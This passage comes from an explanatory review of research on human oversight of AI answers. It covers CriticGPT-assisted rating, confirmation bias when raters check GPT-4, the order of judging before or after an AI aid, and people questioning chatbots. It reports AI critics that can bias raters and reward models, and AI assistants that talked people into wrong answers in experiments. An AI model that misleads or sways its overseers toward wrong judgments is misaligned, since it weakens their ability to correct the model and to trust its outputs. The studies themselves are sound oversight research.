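OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperform people without it 60% of the time. This is a preference rate, not a detection rate. When contractors compared an aided critique with an unaided one, they preferred the aided one 60.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The standard error is about 2.4 points, so the preference is real but modest. They preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques to unaided human ones at about the same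 rate, 62.8%.

### Choosing the correct program

A thorough critique doesn't guarantee an accurate rating. McAleese and colleagues tested rating accuracy directly in a smaller experiment on competition programming problems. They gave contractors two programs, one that passed all its tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program and couldn't run the code.

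The critiques didn't help significantly. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find problems hard enough to challenge the contractors, and a critic that made one attempt at each solution couldn't spot the bugs. They used an early critic without the search procedure, so the finished CriticGPT might have done better. Still, this task is closer than critique writing to the comparisons used in training, and Saunders and colleagues also failed to show that model critiques made comparisons more accurate.

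The two results are compatible if critics help most with bugs that people could recognize once shown them. On the hardest problems, the critic may not find a real bug, and the contractor can't easily tell whether its complaints are right. OpenAI acknowledges that its raters sometimes mislabeled answers after seeing invented problems, but gives no rate.

### When raters agree about a critique

McAleese and colleagues also measured how often two contractors preferred the same critique, breaking ties at random. The contractors often disagreed about critiques of real code that had received a low rating and came with no description of a bug. They agreed more often when the code had a planted bug and came with a description of it. The researchers again plotted the rates without printing the numbers.

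Contractors answered separate questions about each critique. They agreed more on whether it mentioned the described bug than on whether it was thorough or contained a nitpick, probably because checking for the bug only requires comparing the critique with the bug's description, while judging thoroughness requires knowing everything that is wrong with the code.

The description probably helped, but this comparison can't show how much. The two sets of code came from different sources, and planted bugs tend to be more severe, so contractors might have agreed more about them anyway. A fairer test would use the same code and show the description to only half the contractors.

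Higher agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes either, since contractors who all look for the described bug may all overlook a second one.

### Answers that a first rater called flawless

The experiment most relevant to factual rating used ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT, without the search procedure, write one critique of each answer in a large subset. When the critique reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers that a first rater had called flawless.

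Critiques may not account for all of the fourfold difference in how often people found a serious problem, because the two groups of answers were different. Reviewers with critiques saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the second raters saw answers whether or not it would have flagged them. If CriticGPT is any good at picking out bad answers, unaided raters would also have rejected more than 6% of the flagged ones.

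How much of the gap selection could explain depends on the share of answers that CriticGPT flagged, which McAleese and colleagues leave out of their account. Call that share f. The 6% is an average over flagged and unflagged answers:

6% = f × (unaided rate on flagged answers) + (1 − f) × (unaided rate on unflagged answers)

Since the second term can't be negative, the unaided rate on flagged answers can't be higher than 6% divided by f.

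| Share of answers flagged | Highest possible unaided rate on flagged answers | Least that seeing the critique must have added |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | Nothing |
| 25% | 24% | Nothing |
| 50% | 12% | 12 points |
| 75% | 8% | 16 points |

If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers or fewer, selection alone could explain the whole difference. If it flagged half, seeing the critique must have added at least 12 points. These limits depend on both tests using similar answers and the same standard for a poor rating. The standard may have differed, because reviewers with critiques were asked about what the critique had found, while the second raters simply rated the answer.

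Even the part that selection can't explain may not be an improvement, because, as in Saunders and colleagues' main experiment, there were no gold labels to show how often reviewers accepted a bad critique. Reviewers didn't confirm a substantial problem in the other 76% of flagged answers, which is somewhat reassuring because it means they weren't accepting every critique.

McAleese and colleagues also found that reviewers found a problem more often when the critique had a high score from their reward model. The reward model might be able to detect bad answers, but it was trained to favor critiques that contractors liked, so high-scoring critiques might just be more convincing.

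### A control that separates selection from influence

Researchers could separate these effects by showing the same flagged answers to some raters with the critique and to others without it. They would run CriticGPT on all the answers in advance, assign raters to the two conditions at random, and have everyone use the same rating form. The results in this table are invented.

| Answers | What raters see | Rated poor |
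|---|---|---|
| Random sample of "flawless" answers | The answer | 6% |
| Flagged answers | The answer | 14% |
| Flagged answers | The answer and a notice that an AI found a problem | 17% |
| Flagged answers | The answer and the critique | 24% |

Here selection accounts for 8 of the 18 points between the top and bottom rows, the notice adds 3 by making raters suspicious, and the text of the critique adds the other 7. If each condition used a separate sample, the researchers would need about 240 answers per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 14% and 24%, and about 520 for one between 17% and 24%. Using the same flagged answers in each condition would reduce these numbers somewhat.

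They would also need gold labels from experts who check the flagged answers against sources without seeing the critiques. The critiques should lead raters to reject a larger share of the answers that the experts find wrong. If raters also reject a larger share of the answers that the experts find correct, the increase consists of false alarms caused by the critiques. Because the critic flagged all of these correct answers, that increase would directly measure over-reliance.

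Shi and colleagues show why it helps to use the same items with and without an aid. In one of their tasks, people judged whether an AI agent's plan was safe. On detailed unsafe plans, their accuracy fell from 89.7% without an aid to 81.2% with candidate answers from a model and to 84.9% when a model split up the task. Accuracy on safe plans rose. Every condition used the same plans, so differences in the plans can't explain these changes. People with an aid seem to have become more willing to call plans safe, although differences between the groups of raters could explain some of the change.

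### Whether aided ratings produce better models

McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data and a better model. They write that an ideal experiment would be to train one model on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them, then compare the code the two models produce. They didn't run this experiment because of the cost.

They give a reason to doubt this assumption. Critiques may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and consistent biases could do more harm than scattered mistakes, which a reward model trained on many ratings can partly average out. Suppose a critic always flags code for lacking error handling, and raters usually agree. The reward model would learn to penalize short, correct programs, and the model in training would learn to pad its code. The same could happen with facts if a critic regularly labeled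 true but little-known claims unsupported.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, came closer to running the missing experiment. They had people check which of two responses was better under three sets of conditions, then measured how much each set of labels improved a reward model's average score on several standard tests.

| What people had when labeling | Reward model's score | Gain |
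|---|---|---|
| Before adding any of these labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with model-written notes on the task and what a good response needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The full procedure required people to fact-check with a search engine and to have an AI run any code whose correctness was in question. They could consult AI assistants but could not leave the whole judgment to them.

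The same people labeled a different set of examples under each condition. As a check, Liu and colleagues had trained reward models on the three sets before the experiment, and the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. Differences between the examples could therefore explain the 0.4-point gain from unaided labels, but they less easily explain the full procedure's 2.1-point lead over labels made with notes alone.

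This is encouraging evidence that aided labels can be better training data, but it doesn't show which aid improved them. For questions with objective answers, the procedure also had an AI judge in advance whether each response was correct, so people might have improved the labels by finding evidence or just by adopting the AI's accurate verdicts. The tests also covered much more than factual accuracy, and a better reward model doesn't guarantee a better chatbot. Liu and colleagues found that higher scores on one popular reward-model test didn't reliably mean higher scores on others.

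Other recent work trains models on critiques without using them to help raters. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a reward model on 60,000 pairs of responses, 12,000 of which come with critiques derived from human ones. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has a weaker model criticize a stronger model's answers, and trains the stronger model on a critique only if it is relevant and leads to a correct revision. That filter keeps out many bad critiques, but it requires the correct answer, which a developer who needs human raters often doesn't have.

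Aided ratings can also distort a developer's tests of whether training worked. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people labeled quotes by theme, some after seeing GPT-4's suggestions. The researchers scored GPT-4 against the human labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrong labels. For one theme, GPT-4 scored 0.28 against labels from people who worked alone and 0.82 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

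Choosing a theme is more subjective than checking a fact, so the effect on factual ratings may be smaller. But if raters adopt a critic's mistakes, a model that makes the same mistakes will look more accurate than it is. A fair test of a model trained on aided ratings would therefore need gold labels from people who haven't seen the critic's output.

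## Research questions from the model whose answer is being checked

A rater may accept a critique without checking it. A model could instead suggest questions for the rater to research. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with questions that GPT-4 wrote about its own answers.

The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain to judge 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, so most raters wouldn't know the answers. For each question, raters first estimated the probability that each option was correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing its answers were usually but not always right, and estimated again. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final estimate. A random half of the raters also received six research questions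 with each answer.

One item was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The options differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku*, arguing that it means "cry" and that *krixa* means "scream". It gave high priority to its research questions about the exact meaning of each word, and lower priority to others, such as whether the phrase for "at the funeral" was right.

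Raters with the research questions got 73% of the answers right, and raters without them got 74%. The difference could easily be chance, but its standard error is only about one point, so research questions of this quality are unlikely to have helped these raters by more than a point or so.

The researchers recruited raters in two waves. In the first, raters with the research questions did significantly worse than the others (72% compared with 74%). In the second, the researchers offered $15 for each correct answer and relaxed the time rules, and the gap disappeared. The second wave had only 39 people, so the change may mean little.

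### Accepting every answer

GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly (75%). A rater who accepted every answer would have scored slightly higher than the average rater in either group. The average rater spent about 16 hours on research and earned at least $840.

In many experiments, including Kim and colleagues' with Theta, the AI is wrong half the time, so people who copy it score only 50%. Recchia and colleagues let GPT-4 choose which answer to defend, which makes copying harder to beat. This is also closer to the choice a developer faces, since the developer could keep the model's answers.

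Accepting every answer gives a detection rate of zero, but raters can match its accuracy and still catch errors. An accuracy of 74% means about 35.5 of 48 questions judged correctly, so raters must have rejected about one right answer for every wrong answer they rejected. If a rater rejected 4 of the 12 wrong answers and 4.5 of the 36 right ones, the detection rate would be 33% and the false-alarm rate 12.5%, so the rater could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. A developer who wanted a list of suspicious answers might prefer that rater to none.

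The scores suggest that raters accepted most of GPT-4's answers. If each rater had an independent 74% chance of getting each question right, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The standard deviation among raters without research questions was only 4 points, so they tended to get the same questions right and the same ones wrong. Copying GPT-4 would produce that pattern, but so would a mix of very easy and very hard questions.

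### More confident after research, even in wrong answers

The table shows the probability that raters typically gave to the correct option at each stage. The figures are approximate because they are converted from averages the researchers reported on a logarithmic scale.

| | Before GPT-4's answer | After reading it | After research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer only | 53% | 63% | 79% |
| Answer and research questions | 54% | 64% | 76% |

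This result may not show progress. GPT-4 was right three times in four, so raters would become more confident in the correct option, on average, even if research only made them trust GPT-4 more.

Recchia and colleagues therefore looked separately at the answers GPT-4 got right and those it got wrong. Research raised raters' confidence in GPT-4's answers in both cases, though confidence rose less over the whole procedure when the answer was wrong. The research questions didn't help with this, since raters who had them gained less confidence in right answers than the other raters did, but just as much in wrong ones.

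The researchers attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency of people to look for and favor information that fits their beliefs. Raters started their research expecting GPT-4 to be right, and many seem to have treated anything that agreed with part of its answer as evidence in its favor. The same thing happened in the second wave, when raters could earn a bonus for accuracy.

One rater followed all the suggested questions about a medical condition and found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", even though GPT-4's answer was wrong. The rater concluded that GPT-4 must be right and wrote that they could have put the probability at 100%.

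Finding no contradiction should reassure a rater more when the search was more likely to expose a wrong answer. Suppose a rater thinks an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that research turns up an apparent contradiction for 5% of right answers. If research also turns one up for 80% of wrong answers, finding none should raise the rater's estimate to about 93%, but if it turns one up for only 20% of wrong answers, the estimate should rise to just 78%. Twenty minutes of reading about an unfamiliar area of law is probably closer to the 20% case.

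Another rater wrote that their research hadn't come close to settling a legal question, so they leaned towards GPT-4's answer because it was usually right. This is a sensible way to choose an answer, as long as the rater doesn't become more confident in it because the search failed.

### What GPT-4 suggested looking up

The research questions were often poor. Recchia and colleagues asked experts which of the 72 questions for GPT-4's 12 wrong answers would probably lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. The experts chose only 28 (39%). Every wrong answer had at least one such question, but four had only one.

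GPT-4's priority ratings helped somewhat. The experts, who didn't see the ratings, approved 22 of the 43 questions marked as high priority and only 6 of the other 29. A rater who researched only the high-priority questions would still have spent about half the time on ones the experts didn't approve.

A model that has misunderstood a problem may fail to identify which of its assumptions are doubtful. In the Lojban example, four of the six questions were about whether part of GPT-4's own translation was correct. Checking those parts could expose a wrong definition, but not something the model had overlooked. The researchers had asked GPT-4 to point out important omissions from its answer, so the instructions weren't the problem. Questions from a more capable model, or from one that hadn't written the answer, might work better.

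### What a group that researched first would add

Every rater in the randomized comparison saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so the comparison measures the effect of the research questions but not how much the answer itself influenced raters. Confirmation bias is a plausible reason why raters grew more confident in wrong answers. GPT-4 may also have answered incorrectly on questions where the most accessible web pages are misleading, in which case people who had never seen its answer might have moved towards the same wrong option.

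The extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) includes ten people who researched all 48 questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but with a standard deviation of 12 points. The two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 raters in the main experiment, and the two worst scored 50% and 58%. People weren't assigned to this group at random, and with only ten of them the average has a standard error of about 4 points.

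If the wide spread is real, seeing the model's answer may move good and bad researchers towards the same score. That would make majority votes less useful, because raters would make more of the same mistakes.

A better experiment would randomly assign raters to see the answer before or after their research. Raters in the second group would record an initial judgment after researching, then read the answer and decide whether to change their minds. If their initial judgments favored GPT-4's wrong answers much less than the first group's judgments after research did, seeing the answer early must have biased the first group. If both groups favored the wrong answers equally, the sources would be the more likely cause.

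The second group's revisions would also show how many mistakes raters corrected after seeing the answer and how many correct judgments they changed to wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly recommends having people's own predictions, so that researchers can compare the final decisions with those of the person alone, the AI alone and the best possible combination of the two. Recchia and colleagues did collect estimates before showing GPT-4's answer, but raters hadn't done any research by then, so most of the estimates were little better than guesses.

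Asking raters to do their own research first is practical. In one condition of *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), crowdworkers had to find evidence about a news article and paste in a link before rating it. Showing them a model's answer after they gave their rating would turn this condition into the missing group.

### Judging before seeing the aid

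Experiments in medicine have compared showing people an AI's findings before and after they record their own. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding in 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings along with each image, while others recorded their own before seeing the AI's and could then revise them.

The radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, those who saw its findings immediately did slightly better. Judging first took no longer overall.

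A trial with doctors comes closer to the missing comparison, because one group could use Google and medical references before seeing the AI's opinion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors written cases to diagnose and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss them. Graders scored the doctors' reasoning as well as their diagnoses. Doctors in that group scored 75% before seeing GPT-4's opinion and 82% after. Doctors who had GPT-4 from the start scored 85%, and neither group did better than GPT-4 alone. The 3-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the doctors who saw GPT-4 first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about 9 points.

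When the doctors went first, their answers also influenced GPT-4's. Doctors pasted their answers in with the case, though the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to analyze the case before considering the doctors' answers. In a sample of cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen any doctor's answers. A rating project that has people judge first should therefore not show their judgments to the model.

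A model can still talk people out of a correct answer when they judge first. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI that argued for a position the researchers assigned. When people didn't learn the correct answers, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%.

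Raters seldom find out whether they were right, so the figures without feedback are more relevant to them. But Jones and colleagues chose questions that people tended to get wrong, and told participants not to look anything up. People may be less willing to change a judgment they have researched.

Judging first is one of several ways to make people think before they accept advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested others, such as adding a disclaimer or leaving out the direct answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some cases, but people sometimes ignored good advice as a result.

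When the aid is more accurate than the raters, these results give a project no reason to expect higher accuracy from having raters judge before they see it. Judging first does preserve a judgment that the aid hasn't influenced, which the project can use to measure how much raters rely on the aid or to check the aid itself. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a labeling project that shows annotators a model's labels only after they have made their own. The model found some examples that the annotators had overlooked.

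### People who question a chatbot

An earlier experiment had suggested that people could answer questions more accurately than a model just by talking to it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat freely with an Anthropic model while they answered multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Others came from QuALITY and were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the whole story.

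| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People using the model did much better than either the model or people alone. But each column is based on only four people. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who did much better than the others without help, because they wanted to study people who knew less than the model.

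Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which real raters usually can't do. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that such feedback could teach people when to trust a model. The feedback may have had little effect here, since accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

Participants said they asked the model about each option separately, restarted the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself, and asked for individual facts before asking for an answer. One wrote that asking for facts first helped them avoid getting "primed into believing false answers". For the story questions, participants asked the model for quotes and looked them up in the text.

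They were still too confident. On the exam questions where their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and doubt that careful questioning explains the exam results. People whose final answer was right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those whose final answer was wrong. Accuracy was highest when people hadn't consulted the model. They found the same pattern in a replication with a stronger model. They suggest that people answered the questions they knew the answers to and otherwise accepted what the model told them.

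A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. The exam questions had four options, so people who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57%, as Bowman and colleagues' participants did alone. Suppose they kept the answers they knew and took the model's answer to everything else:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 75.5%

They actually scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the model does as well on questions people can't answer themselves as on the others, and it probably does worse. But people could have scored this well without catching any of the model's mistakes.

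The link between long conversations and wrong answers is weaker evidence, because hard questions would lead to both. People may have questioned the model carefully and still failed on the hardest questions.

For the story questions, Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy. The same calculation gives about 72%, nearly 5 points below people's actual score. With four people, that gap could be due to chance, but it fits their account of checking the model's quotes against the story.

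If people succeed mainly by supplying facts that the model lacks, their advantage will shrink as models learn more. To see what happens when people have little to add, Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment in which 192 Prolific users discussed questions from the same four fields with GPT-3.5, without searching the web. Before the conversation, participants answered 55% of the questions correctly, barely better than guessing between two options.

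GPT-3.5 alone scored 75%. People who chatted with it scored 69%, which was significantly lower. People who read its arguments for both options before chatting scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

Each person had four questions, exactly one of which GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly. People got 72 of the 192 questions that GPT-3.5 had missed right (37.5%), which implies that they got about 82% of the rest right. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 argued for the correct answer this time. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both.

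Reading arguments for both options improved raters' accuracy on the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Si and colleagues' raters also did better where ChatGPT was wrong, but they did worse where it was right. Recchia and colleagues found no sign of such a decline.
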